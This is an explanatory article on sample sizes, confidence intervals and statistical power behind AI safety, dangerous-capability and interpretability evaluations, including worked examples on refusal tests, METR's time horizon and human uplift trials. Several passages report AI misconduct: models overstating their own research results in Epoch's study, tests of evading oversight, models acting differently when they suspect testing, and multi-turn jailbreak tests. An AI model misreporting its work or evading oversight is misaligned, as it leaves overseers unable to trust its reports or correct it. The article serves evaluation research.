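# Sample sizes and statistical power behind interpretability and safety evaluation claims

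## What do sample size, confidence intervals and power mean when an AI model is tested?

AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers test language models to support claims about them. Safety evaluation looks at what a model does, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. Interpretability studies the internal activity behind what a model does, such as whether a certain pattern inside it represents deception. In both fields, testers examine a limited sample, perhaps 50 prompts or 200 excerpts of text, and then generalize to many more cases. Statistics has standard tools for working out how far they can generalize, which depends partly on the sample size.

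### Items as a sample

An item is one question, prompt or task in an evaluation. A trial is one scored attempt by the model. Testers may run several trials on the same item, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time.

Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluations are experiments, and that the people who run them have largely ignored what researchers in other sciences know about planning and analysing them. Miller starts by treating the test items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of items that could have been in the test. The tester wants to know the model's average score over that population, and the observed score is an estimate of it. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of the same work, calls the population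 a "question universe".

Suppose a developer sends a model 50 harmful requests and counts the refusals to estimate how it will handle the requests that users will send. A second team that wrote 50 requests of the same kind would get a somewhat different score from the same model. Chance affects both the choice of items and the model's answers. Miller accordingly splits the score on each item into the average the model would reach over endless trials and a random deviation from that average. Running more trials per item reduces the error from variation in the model's answers, but only adding items reduces the error from the choice of items.

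The choice of test items counts as a source of error only when a claim extends beyond those items, as safety claims nearly always do. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the model's performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a model always gives the same answers, its score has no sampling error when the claim concerns only the 50 items in the test, but it does when the claim extends to similar items. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

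Most test items aren't actually drawn at random. Test writers compose them, collect them from the internet or have another model produce them, and there is no master list of harmful requests to draw from. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that assumptions of random sampling are easy to write down but hard to satisfy. The calculations below therefore apply only to items produced in the same way as those in the test. If real users ask for harmful things in ways the test writers never thought of, the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas show, and adding more items of the same kind won't correct for this.

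### The standard error and two intervals

Let $n$ be the number of items, each attempted once, and $p$ the share on which the model succeeds. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the value that unlimited data would give, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the model refuses 40 of 50 harmful requests, $p$ is 0.80 and the standard error is the square root of 0.16/50, or about 5.7 percentage points. The simple normal 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, because 95% of the area under a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Here that is 11 points each way, giving an interval from 69% to 91%.

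Because $n$ sits under a square root, precision is expensive. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many items.

The simple interval has a weakness. It computes the standard error from the observed score, which is itself uncertain, and with small samples or scores near 0% or 100% the result can be badly wrong (a later section takes up how badly). The interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids most of the trouble by turning the question round. It takes each possible true rate in turn, works out the standard error that this rate would imply, and keeps the rate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The rates at the two edges are the solutions of a quadratic equation, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, derive step by step. Written out, the interval is

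$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of the agency's statistics handbook, has the same formula as two separate limits. For 40 refusals out of 50 the middle of the interval is 77.9% and the half-width 10.9 points, which gives 67% to 89%.

Wilson's interval is about as wide as the simple one in this case, but it sits two points lower. Its midpoint is the score the model would have had with roughly two more successes and two more failures. These extra results pull the midpoint towards 50% in a small sample but hardly move it in a large one. For 160 refusals out of 200, which is also 80%, Wilson's interval runs from 74% to 85%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for small evaluations, and later sections use Wilson's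 interval for single proportions.

The "95%" describes how the method performs over many repetitions. If testers repeatedly drew fresh items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the range from 67% to 89% contains the true rate. As Greenland and colleagues put it, any one interval either contains the true value or doesn't. A Bayesian credible interval does give such a probability, but the analyst must state beforehand which rates are plausible.

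### Two kinds of error, and power

Many claims compare two things, such as a model before and after an update. The usual procedure starts from a null hypothesis, which is normally that there is no difference. The tester then calculates a P value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. If P is at or below a cut-off chosen in advance, called the significance level and usually set at 5%, the tester calls the difference statistically significant. A difference is significant at the 5% level when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

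The procedure can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result where no real difference exists, and the significance level is the rate of false positives when the null hypothesis is true. A false negative is a failure to find a difference that does exist. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. It depends on that size, so a test of 50 items may be quite good at detecting a large drop in performance but very poor at detecting a modest one. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference the study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Miller suggests calculating it before the test to decide whether the evaluation is worth running.

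Take a developer who has updated a model and wants to know whether it still refuses harmful requests. In truth the old version refuses 90% of such requests and the new one 80%, so the share that gets through has doubled. The developer sends 50 requests to the old version and 50 different ones to the new version. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 7 points, so the observed gap has to reach nearly 14 points before it counts as significant, and the true gap is only 10. By the normal approximation, the power is 29%. Out of every 100 developers who ran this study, about 71 would find no significant change. The refusal rate would have to fall by some 22 points, to 68%, before the study had an 80% chance of noticing. With 200 requests for each version the power against the real 10-point fall would be about 81%. (Sending the same requests to both versions usually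 helps as well, and the arithmetic for that comes in a later section.)

Tests are usually designed with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, which allows a 20% false-negative rate, four times the false-positive rate. Greenland and colleagues observe that this convention favours the null hypothesis. In much of science that caution is defensible, because it makes researchers slow to announce discoveries. In safety testing, however, the null hypothesis is often that nothing has got worse, so the convention protects the developer from false alarms but increases the risk to anyone a missed problem would harm.

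### "No significant difference" is a weak finding

Suppose the developer's study matches the true rates exactly, with 45 refusals out of 50 for the old version and 40 out of 50 for the new. The P value is 0.16, which is not significant, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 24 percentage points to a rise of 4. The data are as compatible with a fall of 20 points, which would triple the share of harmful requests that get through, as they are with no change. A report that took the P value to mean the update did not affect refusals would be wrong to do so.

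A P value depends on both the size of a difference and the precision of the study. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials with the same observed difference of 3. The standard error is 2 in one trial, which gives a P value of 0.13, and 1 in the other, which gives 0.003. Someone who sorted the trials into "effect" and "no effect" would say they conflict, though they found the same difference.

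Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, cites an estimate that around half of scientific papers wrongly report non-significant results as showing no effect. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a medical review, points out that cutting the number of participants makes a non-significant result much more likely without making the two groups any more alike. If a non-significant result counts as a pass, developers therefore have an incentive to test less, because a smaller sample improves their odds of passing.

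Testing each language model separately can miss a decline across many of them. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* re-examined a comparison of 25 models on 100 school mathematics problems and on rewritten versions of the same problems. Tested individually, 21 of the 25 showed no significant difference, but most of the models did worse on the rewritten problems. When the analysis took seven roughly independent models together, the drop was just significant for one choice of seven (P = 0.047) and just short of significance for another (P = 0.078). This is weak evidence of a decline, and the rewritten problems may simply have been harder.

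Even when a test has high power, finding nothing doesn't fully justify concluding that there is no effect. Over many repetitions, a test with 90% power would miss an effect of one particular size, fixed before anyone saw the data, 10% of the time. That is different from a 10% chance that a test which found nothing has missed something. The confidence interval is a better guide to what an individual result shows.

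Testers can use an equivalence test to show that a difference is too small to matter, as long as they first decide how small that is. Halsey explains the method with the heart rates of red deer. The researcher decides in advance that a difference under 10 beats per minute does not matter, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction. (The figure is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) For the updated model, the developer might set a margin of 5 points. If the model refused 900 out of 1,000 requests before the update and 895 out of 1,000 after it, the 90% interval runs from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 1.7, which supports the claim that refusals have not changed by an amount that matters. Counts of 45 and 40 out of 50 do not support that claim. When only a fall would be worrying,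 only the lower end of the interval has to lie within the margin.

### What gets counted

All of this depends on $n$, which isn't always obvious. Ten trials on each of 20 items produce 200 scores, but the scores on one item resemble each other, which statisticians call clustering. A tester who enters 200 into the standard error formula will therefore usually get an interval that is too narrow. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the clustered ones, and here it is between 20 and 200. The right unit to count also depends on the kind of claim.

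A safety benchmark is a fixed set of items for measuring some aspect of safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests or avoiding false statements. Its score is usually the share of items on which the model behaves as it should. The sample size is the number of items.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Many consist of questions or practical tasks, often with several trials on each, so both the questions or tasks and the trials need to be counted. Human uplift trials instead compare how well people perform a risky task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without the model's help. The unit to count in these trials is the person, however many steps or answers each person contributes.

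A language model's internal activity as it processes text is a set of long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite this activity as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. A feature is a direction or unit in the activity that researchers take to stand for a concept. Its label is a short description of what makes it active, such as "requests for medical advice". Usually one language model writes the label after reading excerpts on which the feature was active, and a model then scores the label by using it to predict the feature's activity on other excerpts. The sample size for a test of the label is the number of text excerpts. A claim that the feature belongs to the model, rather than to one particular SAE, needs a count of training runs,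 because an SAE trained from a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) may learn different features.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activity. To build one for deception, they collect honest and deceptive passages, record the model's activity on each, and fit the classifier to tell the two apart. Its accuracy is the share of new passages it sorts correctly. The unit is again the text excerpt, but passages that share a topic or template are clustered, so the number of topics or templates may matter more than the number of passages.

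A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name. To test the claim, they disable or replace the components outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains across a set of prompts. For a claim about one model, the sample size is the number of prompts. If the claim is that models of this design generally solve the task this way, the sample size is the number of trained models, so a study of a single model has a sample size of one.

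## How many test items do safety and dangerous-capability evaluations rest on?

Public safety benchmarks typically have a few hundred items. Dangerous-capability evaluations range from several hundred written questions down to a single research problem. The tests that most resemble the dangerous activity tend to have the fewest items, because realistic tasks are expensive to build and run.

### Public safety suites

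*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight evaluation suites that people cite to support releasing a model. The table gives Kaur's item counts for five of them. The last column gives the half-width of the 95% Wilson interval at a score of 50%, where the interval is widest.

| Suite | Items | What an item tests | Half-width at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Whether the model answers a safe request that looks harmful | 6.2 points |
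| StrongREJECT | 313 | Whether the model gives real help with a forbidden request | 5.5 points |
| HarmBench | 400 | Whether an attack gets harmful behaviour out of the model | 4.9 points |
| AdvBench | 520 | Whether the model obeys a harmful instruction | 4.3 points |
| SafetyBench, Chinese subset | 2,100 | Whether the model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice safety question | 2.1 points |

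These counts are enough for a rough score, but separating two similar models or showing that a harm is rare takes far more items. They also aren't interchangeable. XSTest's 250 safe prompts measure over-refusal, so a good score on them is no evidence that a model refuses harmful requests. The SafetyBench subset is large, but it excludes questions with highly sensitive keywords so that commercial models' filters would not block the test. It contains 300 questions sampled from each of seven categories, so a claim about one category rests on 300 items.

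Developers also test on private sets. In 2023 Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 held-out prompts, sampling five responses to each, or 1,640 in all. On four prompts the model produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that this gives a rate per prompt, 4 out of 328, but not a rate per response, because Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because responses are what users receive.

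Item counts can be much larger when a model writes the items or when they come from ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With that many tasks, the choice of tasks adds little error unless flags are very rare. The open questions are whether the flags are accurate and whether the model behaves the same way when it suspects it is being tested.

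### Dangerous-capability tests

Biology has the largest test sets because experts can write questions faster than they can build laboratories. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, included in the August 2025 GPT-5 system card, has 156 questions about errors in 52 laboratory protocols.

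Newer tests are designed to resemble actual research more closely, and they are much smaller. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of two from November. In Bio-Probe, a model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result supports a given hypothesis. For this test, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the other test, by the firm Sequitur Research, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. OpenAI describes both as exploratory.

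Even 21 overstates the size of Bio-Probe if results from the same academic resemble each other. Kaur gives the standard correction, in which the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of items per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Seven academics with 21 results average three each. If the correlation were 0.3, the 21 results would carry as much information as 13 independent ones. By the same reckoning, TroubleshootingBench's 156 questions, three to a protocol, would be worth about 98.

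*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) has 40 cybersecurity tasks taken from hacking competitions. For AI research, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs (system card, May 2025). OpenAI used 20 problems that had delayed its own major projects (2025 system cards). *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has seven research-engineering tasks, and Epoch AI used one research problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026).

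Tests of autonomy measure what a model can do without a person directing it. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents five challenges on evading oversight and 11 on a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. As of January 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, had 228 tasks in its main suite, including 31 that would take a skilled person eight hours or more.

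| Area | Test | Date | Items | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | 322 questions | Experts' average score, 22.1% |
| Biology | TroubleshootingBench | August 2025 | 156 questions on 52 protocols | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts |
| Biology | Bio-Probe | November 2026 | 21 results | The experiments' outcomes |
| Biology | Simulated lab automation | November 2026 | 3 organisms | Exploratory |
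| Cyber | Cybench | 2024 | 40 tasks | Time of the fastest human team |
| AI research | Hard SWE-bench problems | May 2025 | 42 problems | 50% solved |
| AI research | OpenAI's project bottlenecks | 2025 | 20 problems | Each cost staff at least a day |
| AI research | RE-Bench | 2024 | 7 tasks | Experts' eight-hour attempts |
| AI research | Epoch AI's invention task | October 2026 | 1 problem | Gain from a human-made method |
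| Autonomy | Stealth and situational awareness | 2025 | 16 challenges | Number solved |
| Autonomy | METR's suite | January 2026 | 228 tasks | Time people need |

### Thresholds

Some tests have a numerical threshold. Anthropic's 2025 threshold for the 42 software problems was fixed at solving more than half on average over ten trials of each. OpenAI's threshold for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile score of 12 experts with PhDs, so it is also an estimate from a small sample. If the 12 are a random draw from experts of that kind, there is a 7% chance ($0.8^{12}$) that all of them score below the true 80th percentile for such experts. A model could then beat all 12 without reaching the true 80th percentile.

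The main verdicts in the 2026 cards are not determined by the share of test items a model solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. The reasons are that it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, across a range of tests, and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had counted as disqualifying in that model. On AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of development that it can attribute to AI, and found none. That finding is based on a period of months at one company, so adding test items would not enlarge the sample. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research.

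OpenAI sorts models into levels called High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A few successes of that kind would be strong evidence that a model has reached the level. To conclude that a model has not reached it, testers have to rely on failures, so the number and variety of tasks matter a great deal. Small samples are therefore a bigger problem when testers conclude that a model falls short of the level than when they conclude that it has reached it.

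The verdicts also change quickly. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classified no model in that family as High for AI self-improvement. By November 17, OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### Which results clear their thresholds?

Claiming that a model lacks a capability requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the threshold, and claiming that it has the capability requires the lower end to be above it.

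Claude Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of the 42 software problems, or 40%. The 95% Wilson interval is 26% to 55%, so the result is not clearly below the 50% threshold. The interval is probably a little wide, since it ignores the averaging over ten trials. The model did score below the threshold on these 42 problems, but the company used them to judge its ability to do AI research, which involves far more than these problems. With the same score on about 88 problems, the whole interval would have been below 50%.

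The virology result is much clearer. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the 322 questions in April 2025, with an interval from 38% to 49%. The experts averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. Their average is also an estimate, but only a large error in it could explain a gap that size. The result doesn't show whether someone who gets good answers from a model can then carry out the work, which researchers study in trials with people.

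Claude 2 gave harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, which puts the 95% confidence interval for its harmful response rate at 0.5% to 3.1%. The whole interval is below 5%, but it includes 1%, so the test can't establish whether the model would meet a 1% limit.

At the smallest sample sizes, hardly any result is decisive. If a model succeeded with all three organisms in the simulated laboratory, the interval for its success rate on similar organisms would run from 44% to 100%, and if it failed with all three, from 0% to 56%. On Bio-Probe, a model that called each hypothesis as supported or unsupported would need 15 right out of 21 for the interval to exclude the 50% expected from guessing, and the lower end would still be only 50.04%. The 21 results come from seven academics, so they are not independent, and allowing for this would widen the interval to include 50%.

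### Why agent tasks are few

In an agent task, a model uses tools over many steps to reach a goal, such as breaking into a server or training a small model. Someone has to build a working environment, write a scoring rule that the model can't cheat, and check that the task is possible.

Expert labour is expensive even for written material. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost around $2 million, and a mathematics benchmark to which more than 60 mathematicians contributed about 300 problems, with fewer than three in some of its 23 categories. They find that such specialised benchmarks often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task. They argue that each sub-task needs its own analysis, so the total number of items can make the evidence for any one skill look stronger than it is.

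To tell whether a person would do better than a model, testers need human baselines, which are records of how people do on the same tasks. Collecting them adds many hours of work. For RE-Bench's seven tasks, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, or nearly 570 hours of skilled work. For *HCAST*, a set of 189 tasks that supplies much of METR's suite, Rein, Becker and colleagues (2025) collected 563 human attempts totaling more than 1,500 hours.

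Evaluators also have little time before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one outside evaluation. The biosecurity group got access on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. An early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in that test. The earlier trials could not count as evidence about the new version, so that test needed new trials.

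### Repeated trials and milestones

The cheapest way to get more data from a few tasks is to run each one several times. Let $B$ be the variance in the model's true success rate from task to task, and $W$ the average variance between trials of the same task. With $n$ tasks and $k$ trials of each, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/k}{n}}$$

Suppose there are 20 tasks, and the model succeeds 90% of the time on half of them and 10% of the time on the other half. Then the between-task variance $B$ is 0.16 and the within-task variance $W$ is 0.09. The standard error is 11.2 percentage points with one trial per task and 9.2 with ten, and more trials per task cannot reduce it below 8.9. Ten trials per task, or 200 in total, give about the same precision as 30 independent trials.

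Repeated trials can also change what the score means. Some testers count a task as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of solving each task on a single attempt scores about 65% with ten attempts per task. OpenAI applies the opposite rule in its multi-turn jailbreak tests, where a separate attacker tries to talk a model into giving harmful help. The model gets credit only if it resists every attempt. If attempts are again independent, a model with a 99% chance of resisting each one would resist all of 100 attempts only 37% of the time. Readers can't interpret a threshold under either rule unless the developer also states the number of attempts.

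Milestone scoring is a way to evaluate agents on tasks they almost never finish. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues used it in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) to test Google's Gemini 1.0 models on tasks related to spreading copies of themselves. They divided each long task into steps and tested the agent on each step with the earlier ones already completed. Multiplying the success rates for the steps gives an estimate of the success rate for the whole task.

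Suppose a task has five milestones and an agent passes each 30% of the time. The agent will finish the whole task in 0.24% of attempts, so 100 full attempts have a 78% chance of producing no successes. Testing each milestone 20 times also takes 100 trials, but yields about six successes per milestone. The resulting estimate of the full-task success rate is only accurate to within a factor of four or five, but it is far more informative than 100 failed attempts.

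In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found that the milestone method reduced the variance of the estimates but underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks. The method assumes that the agent has to pass through the listed steps, but a capable agent may find another route. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, underestimating the success rate makes a model look safer than it is. Milestones are therefore more reliable for recording partial progress than for estimating a small probability of success.

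### METR's time horizon

METR summarizes a model's performance on tasks of very different lengths as one number, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, using 170 tasks that take people from seconds to many hours. A task's length is the time skilled people took to complete it, or an estimate if there was no successful human attempt. Each model typically attempted each task eight times.

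They then fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near 100% for short tasks to near zero for long ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.6, success would be 77% on tasks a quarter as long as the horizon and 23% on tasks four times as long, and the model would reach 80% only on tasks about a fifth as long as the horizon.

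METR computes the interval by repeatedly resampling its data at random and refitting the curve. It resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within each family, then trials of each task, to account for clustering.

METR's task suite is weakest in its number of long tasks. The January 2026 revision expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The following month, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR described the measurement as extremely noisy because the model had nearly saturated the suite.

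A rough calculation shows why the interval is wide. If all 31 long tasks were close to the model's horizon and independent of each other, the success rate on them would be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. With $\beta$ at 0.6, the horizon would then be uncertain by a factor of 2.3 either way, giving a range of roughly 6 to 34 hours. METR's lower limit is about the same, but its upper limit is nearly three times as high. Few tasks in the suite are long enough to show where the model starts to fail consistently, so the data constrain the curve poorly at longer task lengths.

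The interval from 6 to 98 hours spans about four doublings. Kwa and colleagues had found that horizons doubled roughly every seven months, so this is more than two years of progress at that pace. The curve is still useful for showing a trend across many models, since they all attempt much the same tasks and share some of the error. But it is a poor way to establish that one strong model falls below a given limit, and the problem gets worse as models get stronger, until someone writes longer tasks.

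### A conclusion from one research problem

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked in October 2026 whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent one devised by people. The two main models had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

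This test was demanding and realistic, but it had only one item. More experiments or trials would give a better estimate of how these models do on this problem, but not of how they do on others. A model that could match human inventors on half of all such problems would fail on a randomly chosen one half the time, and a model that could match them on nine out of ten would still fail one time in ten. The study is good evidence against the claim that these models could *reliably* replace inventive researchers, but weak evidence about how often they could succeed. Two failures on the same problem also don't count as two independent results, because the problem may be unusually hard for all current models.

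A single case can still establish that something happens. The inflated write-ups show that these models can misreport their own research, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on such reports. A success would likewise have shown that the models had the capability being tested, provided the method was not in their training data. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent one. To repeat the original test on models like these, Epoch would need another unpublished discovery of similar difficulty.

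Epoch also tested six newer models on a wider range of tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. This makes it less likely that the October result was specific to one problem, although the tasks all come from one organisation and most of its work does not involve inventing training methods.

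## How many people take part in uplift trials, and what could those trials detect?

Human uplift trials directly measure how much a model would help a person who wanted to cause harm, which the model's score on a set of tasks doesn't show. But people are harder to find than test items, and most published trials have had fewer than 50 participants in each group.

### How a trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. The control group has internet access, and the treatment group has the model as well. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results without knowing who had the model. Random assignment prevents the most skilled or motivated people from choosing the model and making it look more useful than it is. The control group needs the internet because much dangerous information is already online, and uplift is only the improvement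 over what people can do with the internet alone.

Participants in uplift trials do a stand-in for the dangerous task, such as writing a plan, answering a set of questions or carrying out a harmless laboratory procedure. Most public trials concern biology, but the UK AI Security Institute commissioned one on hacking from RAND, a US research organisation, which published it as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026).

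The unit of analysis is the person, because one person's answers tend to be good or bad together. Suppose 30 people each answer 100 questions, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. Their 3,000 answers carry as much information as 144 independent ones, by the formula for effective sample size in the previous section. If each person answered 1,000 questions, the figure would rise only to 149. A simple safeguard is to give each person one average score and compare the averages of the two groups. If people work in teams, the unit of analysis is the team.

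### How many people are enough?

Let $d$ be the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations of people's scores. For two equal groups, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, since 80% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.84 standard deviations above its centre. For a difference of half a standard deviation, the formula gives 63 people per group, or 64 after correcting for the fact that the standard deviation is estimated from the data. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

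The table turns the calculation round, with the correction included, and gives the smallest difference that groups of various sizes would detect.

| People per group | Detectable with 80% power | Detectable with 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 standard deviations | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 105 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

These are big effects. If a model raised scores by one standard deviation, the average person using it would do better than 84% of the control group. If it raised them by half a standard deviation, the average user would do better than 69%, which could still matter a great deal if the task were a step towards a weapon.

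Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue for 95% power because missing a model that helps someone cross a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. That takes about 1.65 times as many people as 80% power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats power as less important in descriptive studies, where researchers watch how people use a model instead of testing a hypothesis, but still favors larger samples. That is reasonable as long as nobody cites such a study as evidence that a model gives no uplift.

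Readers can judge a null result more easily when the paper reports the minimum detectable effect beside it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which tested whether talking to a model shifts people's values, had 50 people per condition and reported its minimum detectable effect this way.

### RAND's red teams

In 2023, RAND had 15 teams of three play attackers and spend up to seven weeks writing a plan for a biological attack (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Four teams had only the internet, and 11 also had one of two language models. Eight experts scored each plan for feasibility. Average scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that the teams with a model scored 0.94 times as high as the others. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond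 what the models of summer 2023 could assist with.

A comparison of four teams with 11 is too small to support that conclusion, because it has 80% power only for a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations. Twelve of the teams had a similar mix of skills, but the other three had unusual mixes, and all three had access to a model. Walsh (2024) reports that one of the three, whose members were highly experienced with language models, scored almost twice as high as the ordinary teams on the same scenario. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between teams probably mattered much more than access to a model. Such differences widen the spread of scores, which makes any effect of the model harder to detect.

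Walsh adds that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. This is a fair point about small trials, but in RAND's case those differences still wouldn't have shown uplift, because the teams without a model scored slightly higher.

### The dispute over OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet, so each of the four cells had 25 people. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers for accuracy out of 10. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students.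 OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift and said it was not statistically significant.

The second description depends on the significance threshold. OpenAI ran a separate test for each task, measure and group of people, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests (a later section covers the general theory). OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had assessed only that measure, without a correction.

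With five tasks, five measures and two groups of people, there are 50 possible tests. Correcting for all 50 would lower the cut-off from 5% to 0.1%. If GPT-4 really raised experts' scores on one task by 0.8 standard deviations, OpenAI's one-sided test with 25 people in each cell would detect this 87% of the time at the 5% cut-off but only about 34% of the time at 0.1%.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the correction inappropriate. It guards against searching through many comparisons with no prior hypothesis, but this trial had an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. Marcus argued that OpenAI should have used a single test of overall accuracy and that it had, probably by accident, underreported a risk.

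The correction guards against false positives from running many tests. If GPT-4 had no effect, 50 tests at the 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average, which could mislead readers about which tasks the model helps with. Even a single test of total accuracy shouldn't use the 5% cut-off if the analyst chose it after seeing which measures came out well. But this reasoning justifies the correction only for claims about particular tasks. Marcus is right that it doesn't justify using the corrected tests to answer the trial's main question. One test of overall accuracy for each group of people, fixed in advance, would have answered that question with far more power.

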